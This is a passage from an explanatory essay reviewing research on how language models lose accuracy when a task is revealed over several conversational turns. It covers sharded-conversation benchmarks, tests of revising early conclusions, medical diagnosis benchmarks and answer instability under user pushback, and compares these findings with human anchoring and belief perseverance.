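The assistant's guess is like the listeners' inference about the hammer, which was reasonable given what they had heard. Its failure to mark or check the guess has no close match in these experiments, because participants couldn't ask anyone what was true. The closest result is probably that the ranges people give around their estimates are too narrow, since those ranges also leave out most of the uncertainty. Relying on the guess in later answers resembles anchoring. If the assistant still relied on it after being corrected, that would resemble belief perseverance or continued influence. Storing the guess as something the user said looks most like a source-monitoring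 error.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

People lose track of sources partly because they no longer have the original in front of them. The readers in the French experiment, for example, couldn't go back to earlier messages. But a model usually has the whole conversation in its input, including both the guess and the correction, so forgetting isn't a good explanation if its replies still don't reflect the correction.

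Having the original text can even cause the problem. The coding bug, for example, went away when Huang and colleagues removed the model's earlier reply. Nobody can remove a student's memory in this way, and letting the warehouse readers look back at what they had read would presumably have helped them.

The comparison with people works better once a summary or stored note has replaced the conversation. The model then has the content without the original exchange, as a person might years later. The model may be worse off, because the person might still remember working the answer out.

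Even when a model makes the same error as a person, the cause may be different. A model might repeat "month-to-month" because the phrase appears twice in its input, because its training favoured complete answers over questions, or because it learned from text in which people do the same thing. Researchers have measured anchoring in models, but even if a model's estimates shift as far as people's do, any of these could be the cause. The psychologists narrowed down the possible causes by changing one thing at a time, such as whether students wrote an explanation or whether a correction came with an alternative, and experiments on models can do the same.

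People have to judge where a memory came from because they have no reliable label to look up. Engineers can add such a label to a stored note, and some designs for AI memory borrow from source monitoring to do this. Labeling a note as the assistant's guess would be useful whether the model had confused the source or had never represented it.

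## Simulated conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece

Researchers can test how a model performs when it receives missing facts late by choosing a task with a known answer and having a simulated user reveal the task bit by bit.

Laban and colleagues released the main experiment of this kind in May 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Other researchers have since reused its tasks and adapted its method.

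### How the test works

The researchers split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called *shards*. In a *sharded conversation*, the user reveals at most one shard per turn. One instruction is a school maths problem about a boy named Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs. In the first shard, the user asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four shards cover who he is fighting, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

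Because some snowballs melt, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours rather than three. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers one turn earlier will probably say three hours. The model would be assuming, without confirmation from the user, that no snowballs melt, and it would have to drop that assumption when the last shard arrives.

A language model split each instruction into shards and reworded them. The researchers then tested each set of shards in a single message, both in order and shuffled, and discarded any set that scored below 80% of the original wording's score. They reviewed and edited the rest by hand.

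Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the shards and the conversation so far, and chose which shard to reveal next, so it could answer a question from the assistant with the matching shard. Its prompt described a lazy user in a hurry who gives only minimal information. It couldn't ask questions, and if the assistant asked about something that no shard covered, it said something like "I don't know". The models being tested weren't told that the user would leave things out.

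Whenever the assistant offered a complete answer, the software scored it. The conversation ended at the first correct answer or when the shards ran out, and the model kept its best score. This gave models an advantage in sharded conversations, because they had several attempts instead of the single one they got when they saw the whole instruction at once. The researchers also checked a few hundred conversations by hand and found simulator mistakes in fewer than 5%, and mistakes that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%.

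The six tasks had 90 to 120 instructions each. In Code, the model writes a Python function, and in Database, it writes a database query in SQL. In Actions, it writes calls to software tools, such as a music player, and in Math, it gives a number. In Data-to-Text, it writes a caption for a table, and in Summary, it writes a summary with citations of about 20 documents.

The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the best at the time. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three settings, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Two settings were single-message controls, one with the original instruction and one with all the shards in a bulleted list. If the rewording had lost information, scores would have fallen with the bulleted list as well as in the sharded conversation.

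By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has revealed the whole task, whereas the tenant never mentioned the one-year lease. The test therefore measures whether a model corrects a wrong guess once it has the facts, which should be easier than noticing a wrong guess without them.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Models give different replies to the same input, which is why the researchers repeated each instruction. If $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the scores from $N$ runs of one instruction, each between 0 and 100, then

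$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

$P$ is the model's *average performance*. $A$ is its *aptitude*, meaning how well it does in good runs. $U$ is its *unreliability*, the gap in performance between good and bad runs. All three are calculated for each instruction and then averaged.

Suppose a model gets one instruction right in seven runs out of ten. Its average performance on that instruction is 70, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, because its good runs score 100 and its bad runs score 0. Two models with the same average over ten instructions can therefore have very different problems:

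| Results over ten instructions, ten runs each | $P$ | $A$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on six, always wrong on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right in six runs out of ten on three instructions, in seven out of ten on six, and never on the last | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The first model can't do four of the tasks, while the second can do nine of them, but not every time. On pass-or-fail tasks like these, unreliability is roughly the share of instructions on which the model had mixed results.

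### How far scores fell

On average, models in sharded conversations kept 61% of the score they got with the original instruction, a relative drop of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on Math, which is 21 points or 23%, and from 26.5 to 13.3 on Summary, which is 13 points or 50%. The researchers averaged the relative figures, so a low-scoring task like Summary counts as much as the others. They also describe a fall from about 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or a relative drop of 28%.

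Rewording explains little of the drop in scores. With all the shards in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score. Scores were lower in the sharded conversations for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, and the exception, Command A on Data-to-Text, was close to a tie. Scores fell about as much for stronger models as for weaker ones. The drop was similar for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they reply.

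Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. A model that failed could often have succeeded if the user had started again. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user didn't solve this. Unreliability was still 29.7 points in sharded conversations, compared with 2.8 with the original instruction. Apparently, a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

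When Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into two to eight shards and revealed them over separate turns, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even with only two shards.

But long conversations don't always make models do worse. In an extra task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising anything, whereas in the problem about Jay's snowballs, a new fact can change the whole answer. Models seem to do worse when they have to revise earlier work, as you'd expect if they hold on to their early guesses.

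### What the conversations suggest about causes

In one published conversation, the user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what kinds of pastries they were. The model assumed that there were four kinds, including a chocolate croissant, and made up calorie counts for them. When the user said that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model added these as a fifth kind. Later the user explained that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model recalculated the calories for the croissant, which the user had never mentioned.

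By the end, the model had correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for some mini muffins, but it gave only the 45,000 as its answer. Although the invented pastries weren't included in that figure, the researchers think they led to the error indirectly, by making the conversation so complicated that the model stopped working toward a total.

In the Code and Math conversations, models scored higher the later they first attempted an answer. The average score rose from 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later. They couldn't check the other four tasks because models there nearly always answered straight away.

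This is a correlation, since the experiment didn't make the models wait. All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first, so the pattern isn't just a result of better models waiting longer. But models may answer early on certain kinds of instruction, and those may be harder. The stopping rule could also exaggerate the pattern, because a conversation ends at the first correct answer. A first attempt that succeeds therefore always comes in the final turn, while one that fails usually has more turns after it. If the researchers calculated the fifths from only the turns that took place, this alone would put many of the successes in the last fifth.

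Answers also got longer as conversations went on. The last attempts in sharded conversations tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the model received the complete instruction. Models may be keeping leftovers from earlier attempts, like the Jaccard setting in the clustering code. But this too is only a correlation, and length doesn't show what the extra text is. The two averages for correct programs may also cover different instructions, since models don't necessarily get the same ones right in both settings.

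In the Summary task, the user provided a couple of documents per turn. After eight turns, 20% of the citations in the summaries were to documents from the eighth turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. The researchers assigned documents to turns at random, so position probably caused the difference. They didn't show that neglecting the middle turns lowered scores, but it could let a wrong guess about the user persist if the model overlooks a fact that contradicts it.

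Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks. On Database, the conversations with the shortest replies averaged 43.8 and those with the longest averaged 31.3. Actions was the exception, with 41.5 for the shortest and 50.8 for the longest. Each comparison used runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. But longer replies could still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model that has become confused may write more.

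In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models rely too much on their own replies by replacing those replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this reliance may explain less of the drop than the examples suggest.

### Is it wrong to guess?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argued in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026) that early guesses are a reasonable response to training. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model with incomplete information works out what a typical user would probably want and gives a provisional answer.

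They also object that the simulated user rarely corrects a wrong guess. A person who asked about Andrew's pastries and got a list of invented ones would probably complain, but the simulated user just supplied the next shard. The model may then treat that shard as a sign that the user accepts the list. This inference would often be reasonable with a person, but the simulated user moves on whether or not the guess is right.

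I think this objection excuses the guess but not what happens afterwards.

Until the user mentions the melting, three hours is a fair estimate of Jay's time, but the model should then replace it. The objection is stronger against treating the 39% as a measure of ordinary chats, where people may correct a bad guess or give more information at the start. Laban and colleagues, however, think that real conversations would go even worse, because the simulated user always reveals everything in the end. Adding a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, only raised its average on four tasks from 59.1 to 60.2.

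Liu and colleagues split performance into two parts: inferring what the user wants (the intent), and then carrying it out. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is something the user might want and $R$ is a response, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

Suppose a model correctly carries out 95% of the tasks it understands, but understands the user only 60% of the time. If every misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer, the model will be right 57% of the time. Better programming or mathematical skills could raise the 95%, but most of the wrong answers come from misunderstanding the user.

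The formula assumes that once the model has settled on an intent, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its response. That isn't always true. The request for new clustering code was clear, and the model still got it wrong.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because users leave out information and models fall back on what an average user would want. This may be true of the tenant, who never mentions the length of the lease, but it doesn't fit the end of a sharded conversation, when the user has revealed every shard. Models did nearly as well as usual when given the same shards in one message, so the shards contained enough information. The proposed remedy, a "Mediator" model that rewrites the conversation as one clear request, also depends on that information being there.

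As evidence, they cite a nearly constant performance drop of about 60% across the models in the 2025 experiment. They seem to have mistaken the share that models kept for the share they lost. In the original results, models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their performance, with a mean of 61%, so they lost between 34% and 50%. The introduction to the same paper puts the drop at about 30%. Strong and weak models did lose similar shares.

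Their own tests show that the problem had not gone away by early 2026. On Code, Database, Actions and Math, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives 92.7% as GPT-5.2's starting point, but its scores on the four tasks average 91%.)

### Newer models

Two members of the original team returned to the subject in July with *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). Its simulated user changed earlier details and switched tasks as well as revealing new information. GPT-5.5's score on school maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5%.

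*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original design. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of the original Code, Database, Actions and Math tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.73% when the user gave the whole task in one message and 55.43% when the user revealed it across turns, a drop of 36.3 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. This drop looks similar to the 39% from 2025, but Intent-Eval has fewer tasks and scores only the model's last reply.

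In another version, the user proposed changing one detail and then rejected the change. This left the task unchanged, but accuracy fell further, to 47.37%. The longer conversation probably caused some of the drop, since accuracy also fell, to 51%, when the user instead asked two neutral questions about the detail.

In one of these problems, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the model had to say how much more Jairus makes from 20 tasks. The user suggested raising his rate to $0.90, then said this didn't work for them. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Across ten models, the rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the errors that were new in this version. The check looked for the detail anywhere in the reply, including explanations, so the detail didn't always cause the error.

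The rejected idea here came from the user, while the month-to-month lease came from the assistant. Still, a model that sometimes acts on a proposal the user has explicitly rejected is hard to trust with a guess nobody has commented on.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean over all the models in each study, calculated from their individual scores.

| Task | 2025, one message | 2025, across turns | Intent-Eval 2026, one message | Intent-Eval 2026, across turns |
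|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72% | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Database | 88% | 36% | 91% | 39% |
| Actions | 90% | 51% | 95% | 46% |
| Math | 87% | 60% | 94% | 64% |

On Code, several recent models did almost as well when the task was spread across turns as when it came in one message. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 98% to 95%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may be responsible. If so, training can close much of the gap, contrary to what Liu and colleagues argued. Alternatively, the models may have recognised some of the problems. Many come from public benchmarks, and the first message includes the function's name, which could be enough for a model to recall the rest.

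Even this success was fragile for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% on Code when the user revealed the task over several turns, but only 58% when the user also asked two neutral questions about the function's name.

### Why Database scores stay near 40%

Seven of the eight models in Intent-Eval scored between 36% and 43% on Database when the tasks were spread across turns, compared with 86% to 99% when they were given in one message. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 22% across turns. Three models each got 45 of the 107 tasks right, and another two got 46. Because models of such different ability scored so similarly, something about the tasks or the test probably limited their scores. Chen and colleagues don't explain the similarity.

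Information lost in splitting the questions into shards can't be the main reason for the low scores across turns. In the 2025 experiment, 15 models averaged 88% on Database with the original wording, 81% with all the shards in one message, and 36% with the shards spread across turns. Intent-Eval never gives a model all the shards in one message, so its results can't rule out lost information. Scoring only the last reply can't be the main reason either, since the 2025 experiment counted the best attempt and its scores were just as low.

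Models don't always struggle to write database queries over several turns, either. Tack and colleagues used a different set of database questions and found that GPT-5.5's score fell only from 80% to 71%. The user in those conversations revealed new details just twice, but also changed details and switched tasks.

A more likely explanation is that models answer early and the scoring is strict. On Database, models usually write a query in the first turn, before they know which columns or conditions the user wants. The query's results must match the correct ones exactly, so a single column left over from an early guess can make the final answer wrong. Models also answer early on Actions, where scoring is also exact, and their scores there are low too. A proper test would make models wait until the last turn before writing a query.

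The order of the shards may also matter. When Liu and colleagues put them in a logical sequence, GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5% on Database, compared with 40.2% in the original experiment. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

Whatever the cause, a model can be trained to score well above 40%. A retraining method called Intent-OPSD raised Gemma 4 26B's score from 42% to 64% on Database tasks revealed across turns. The conversations must therefore contain enough information to solve many more of the tasks, though training on similar questions may also have taught the model what kind of query the benchmark expects.

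### When the model can look things up

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), Handa and Azad tested whether this helps when a user reveals a question piece by piece. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. The 750 questions they split up each require several facts, such as who created a show that the user can identify only by the fact that its creator also voices one of the characters. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

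Searching raised scores, but models still scored lower in a conversation than when they got the whole task in one message. The average drop was 5.1 points (11.7% in relative terms) when the search used everything the user had said so far, and 7.1 points when it used only the latest message. As in 2025, scores on the best runs fell less than the average. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7.

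The drop is much smaller than 39%, and much of it had little to do with spreading the task over several turns. Handa and Azad also gave models all the shards in one message. Averaged over the seven search methods, the rewording alone lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the shards over several turns raised them by 0.6. BM25, an older keyword-matching method, lost 11.7 points from the rewording but regained 5.2 when the shards were spread out, because each turn gave it another chance to find the right document. HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points from the rewording but another 3.4 from spreading the shards over turns.

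The extra searches may hide some of the harm a conversation does to the model's own performance. Without any documents to search, models lost 2.5 points to the rewording and another 1.5 when the shards were spread over turns. Even when a model found all the documents it needed in both settings, it scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation than with the complete question.

Results varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its results became nearly twice as unreliable.

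## Tests of whether a model gives up an early conclusion

When a model fails in a sharded conversation, the score alone doesn't show whether it held on to an early guess or made an unrelated mistake. Narrower tests record the guess. Researchers give a model part of the evidence and ask for a conclusion, then add evidence that should change it and ask again. They also need cases where the new evidence shouldn't change the conclusion, because otherwise a model that always switched its answer would get a perfect score.

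### Puzzles with a formally correct answer

In *DERELAB* (2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino generate conversations about made-up objects, so that models can't answer from memory. Each conversation opens with background facts and a question. Every later message adds one fact and repeats the question, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown".

Here is a short item that follows the same pattern. Tools are made of titanium. An Atool is a kind of tool, and a Deraw is a kind of Atool. A Kitylu is another kind of tool. Is a Deraw made of titanium?

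| New fact | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | Deraws inherit the property from tools, through Atools |
| A Kitylu is not made of titanium | Yes | Kitylus are on a different branch |
| An Atool is not made of titanium | No | This blocks the path from tools to Deraws |
| A Deraw is made of titanium | Yes | A fact about Deraws themselves overrides an inherited one |

A program finds the right answer at each turn by tracing the paths between the object and the property. Direct facts override inherited ones, and facts about a narrow class override facts about a broad one. If two paths conflict and neither is more specific, the right answer is "unknown".

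Other conversations in the test state default rules, such as "objects that are tools generally are made of titanium", and then introduce exceptions, irrelevant details or experts who disagree. California's presumption of a month-to-month tenancy is also a default rule, and a signed one-year lease overrides it.

Sadhu and colleagues use "anchoring" in a narrower sense than psychologists do. They look only at conversations where the right answer at the end differs from the right answer at the start. A model is anchored if its last answer is wrong and the same as its first. If the conversation about Deraws stopped after the third row, a model that began and ended with "yes" would count as anchored. If the conversation continued to the fourth row, it would be excluded, since "yes" is right at both the start and the end. A model that moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the right final answer was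 "no" would be wrong but not anchored.

With default rules, Qwen3-32B was anchored in 48% of these conversations and GPT-5.1 in 43%, compared with 5% for Gemma-4-31B and 2% for GPT-5-mini. But the rates varied a lot with the type of puzzle, so it would be misleading to conclude from the 43% that GPT-5.1 generally fails to give up early conclusions. On inheritance puzzles like the one about Deraws, its rate was only 5%, while the rate for the small model Gemma-4-E4B rose from 40% to 64%.

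A model with a low anchoring rate may still not revise its answers promptly. When GPT-5-mini's current answer to a default-rule puzzle was "yes", its next answer was right 87% of the time if a new fact supported "yes", but only 20% of the time if the fact counted against it. Since GPT-5-mini was almost never anchored, it may have revised its answers late, or moved to "unknown" instead of "no".

GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of those unfavourable facts as weakening the case for "yes", which makes it look as though it identified the evidence's effect but didn't use it. Sadhu and colleagues tested this interpretation on six other models by asking about the new fact's effect before the main question. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the effect question then fell from 97% to 26%. At least for that model, the correct labels seem to have depended on answering the main question first.

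The format may also have caused much of the anchoring. The instructions were to output one word with no explanation, so most models had no chance to work through the chain of rules. When Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its anchoring rate on default rules dropped from 48% to 3%.

### Early diagnoses

In medicine, *premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. A doctor might decide that a patient with chest pain after a heavy meal has acid reflux and never order the test that would have revealed a heart attack. The doctor's two mistakes are committing early and then not looking for anything that could change the diagnosis.

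In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 models. Their benchmark, MINT, contains 1,035 written cases from five existing sets of medical questions. A language model split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. Revealing them took about nine turns on average. Putting all the pieces back into one message lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, so the splitting lost little information.

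In one version, the model saw the multiple-choice question first and was told to wait until it had enough information to answer. It could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other version, it saw the question only after the whole case.

More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, though models differed greatly. Med42-v2-70B, a model trained for medicine, almost always answered before it had been given any information about the patient. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered in 22% of those cases.

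Models scored about 20 points higher when the question came last than on their first answers when it came first. But this comparison exaggerates the harm of answering early, since a first answer is usually based on less evidence. The final answers are a better test of whether models keep their early conclusions, because by then they have seen the full case in both versions. The table gives results for five models on MedQA, the largest of the five sets. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy of first answers and the published shares of cases in which the answer changed.

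| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Right when question came last | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 85% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 80% | 6% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 56% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 26% | 62% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 3% | 5% |

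GPT-5-mini often answered too early, but this made almost no difference to its final accuracy because it corrected most of its mistakes. MedGemma-1.5-4B hardly ever changed its answers, and its final score was about 25 points lower than when it had to wait to answer. Of these results, this is the closest to premature closure. OLMo-2-7B changed its answers constantly and replaced most of its initially correct answers with wrong ones.

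Fang and colleagues emphasise that commercial models corrected wrong answers 10.6 times as often as they changed right ones to wrong ones. This is encouraging, but you'd expect some of that difference when each turn brings more evidence.

They also found that laboratory results prompted models to answer. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results 75% of the time when they came at turn 2, but only 14% of the time at turn 5 and 8% at turn 10. Part of this drop occurred because the model had already answered many of the cases by turn 5. Its first answer was right between 76.8% and 77.6% of the time, regardless of when the results came.

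MINT can't test the other half of premature closure, which is failing to look for more facts, because it supplies the facts whether or not the model looks for them. A doctor who has settled on reflux may never order the test, and the tenant's assistant never asked about the lease. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the question until the end isn't a practical remedy. People tend to ask their question first, as the tenant did.

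### Giving up sound conclusions

A model can also have the opposite fault and abandon a conclusion it should have kept, as OLMo's results show. A user can sometimes cause this without offering any evidence.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking them multiple-choice questions and then repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. On maths problems, "Think again" reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%, and "You are wrong" reduced GPT-4.1-nano's from 31.5% to 19.1%. Repeating the question to Gemini without these prompts changed its accuracy by no more than 2.8 points, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain Gemini's drop.

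The researchers describe the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right. Let $p_{TF}$ be the probability that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and $p_{FT}$ the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at turn $i$, then

$$a_{i+1} = (1 - p_{TF})\,a_i + p_{FT}(1 - a_i),$$

and over many turns the accuracy settles at

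$$a_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}.$$

Suppose each "Think again" prompt turns 10% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. If the prompt is repeated enough times, accuracy will settle at 33%, whether it starts at 90% or 20%. This helps explain why GPT-4.1-nano improved by about two points on a set of extremely hard questions. It started at only about 10%, so it had few right answers to lose, and even random switching could raise its score.

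These were small or old models, and stronger ones did better. In another version, each challenge came with a reworded question. Over five rounds of "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on maths, while GPT-4o fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on general questions.

Persuasive arguments can sway models more than bare challenges do. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models up to four rounds of arguments for false answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 84% of cases on general knowledge questions, but in only 43% on medical questions. For Llama 3.2-3B, the figures were 4% and 1.5%, and most of its changes came after the first argument. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, since the figures for Llama 3.3-70B were only 45% and 13%. Asking models to state their confidence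 made them give in sooner.

A model can also drop a conclusion because one reason for it has gone, even though another remains. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose whichever candidate had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority. Ten open models all started with the right answer to problems of this kind. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

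Letting the models first write a brief reason raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to check the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 points for the five models that received this instruction.

This is almost the reverse of the firefighter experiment, in which students kept a belief after losing the evidence for it. If a tenant said "ignore what I told you about paying monthly", a model like these might drop a conclusion about the lease that other details still supported. But on bAbI, which tests tracking events in short stories, models did slightly worse when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same.

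Conclusions can also shift without anyone objecting to them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions after reading long texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The figures were 10.8% and 1.7% when the models did their own research instead.

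Changes of position on moral dilemmas show that a long conversation can change a model's conclusions as well as entrench them. Such a change isn't necessarily an error, since the dilemma may have no agreed answer and the other side may have made a good argument.

### Do the findings conflict?

These experiments mostly put models in different situations, so it isn't necessarily contradictory that models were too slow to change their answers in some and too quick in others. In *DERELAB* and MINT, the model receives facts that bear on the answer, but no one says that it is wrong. In the experiments by He and colleagues, it receives an objection without any facts. A model could easily handle one of these situations badly and the other well.

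In the same test, a model can hold on to outdated answers and also abandon correct ones. On *DERELAB*'s inheritance puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B kept its earlier answer in 34% of the conversations where the answer should have changed. On the easier branching puzzles, it switched to a wrong answer after 36% of irrelevant facts. The model had trouble telling which facts mattered, so making it generally more or less willing to change its answer would improve one figure and worsen the other.

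Models seem to make that distinction better when they have room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when short replies prevent a model from finishing its reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting a mistake behave like results of a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. With room to reason, the two no longer behave like one tendency, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This fits Qwen3-32B's improvement in *DERELAB* and the gains from brief reasons in the experiment about priority.

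Whether a model can check a claim also affects how easily it gives in. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always kept to well-established facts under pressure. On harder puzzles, they gave in to a user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. A model can't check what kind of lease a tenant signed, so this suggests it would give in easily if the tenant objected, which would usually be right because the tenant knows what they signed.

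### Holding on until someone objects

One way to reconcile the findings is to suppose that models keep their own premises only until a user questions them. The tenant's assistant would keep writing about notice periods until the tenant first complained, and then drop its assumption that the lease was month-to-month.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested both tendencies in the same models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or offer no opinion. They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

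When Gemma 3 12B was shown its first answer and the adviser offered no opinion, it never changed that answer, which could be sensible because it had no new information. But showing the model its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer was no evidence of its own correctness. Across all types of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

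In an extra experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong number. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying its earlier answers. A model may therefore drop an obviously wrong answer attributed to it but keep a doubtful one. A guess about a lease is more like a doubtful answer, since nothing in the conversation shows that it is wrong.

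When the adviser disagreed, Gemma overreacted. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is right should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so the model should keep its answer. On average, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have when its first answer was hidden. A fall that large in this example would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement had almost exactly the effect it should have. Gemma even gave weight to an adviser that was right half the time, which on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. With its answer hidden, it switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

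The model gave in to disagreement 39.2% of the time when it could see its own answer, compared with 85.0% when it couldn't. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

So models can give too much weight to their own answers and to disagreement at the same time. That makes the proposed explanation plausible for the tenant's assistant, but the experiment differs from the tenant's case in three important ways. The disagreement came from another model rather than a user, and the answers were about geography, on which a user has no special authority. The models also gave their answers openly in reply to a question, whereas the assistant embedded its guess in advice about something else.

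Other results show that this explanation is incomplete. GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its wrong first diagnoses on MedQA without anyone objecting, and Grok 4 changed political positions after only reading. Objecting doesn't always help, either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information caused models to abandon right answers but didn't get them to fix wrong ones. A tenant who only asks "are you sure?" may therefore get a different answer that is no better.

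None of these experiments compares an objection with a passing remark when the premise is a guess about the user. A direct test would have the model itself guess that a tenant rents month to month, then give it the same contrary fact in two ways. The tenant would either write "you're wrong about my lease, it runs until June" or ask whether they can sublet before the lease ends in June. Both messages rule out a month-to-month lease, but the tenant points out the mistake only in the first. If the same model corrected the letter after the first message but not after the second, that would show that the fact alone was not enough to prompt the correction.

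## Tests of whether a model asks or assumes

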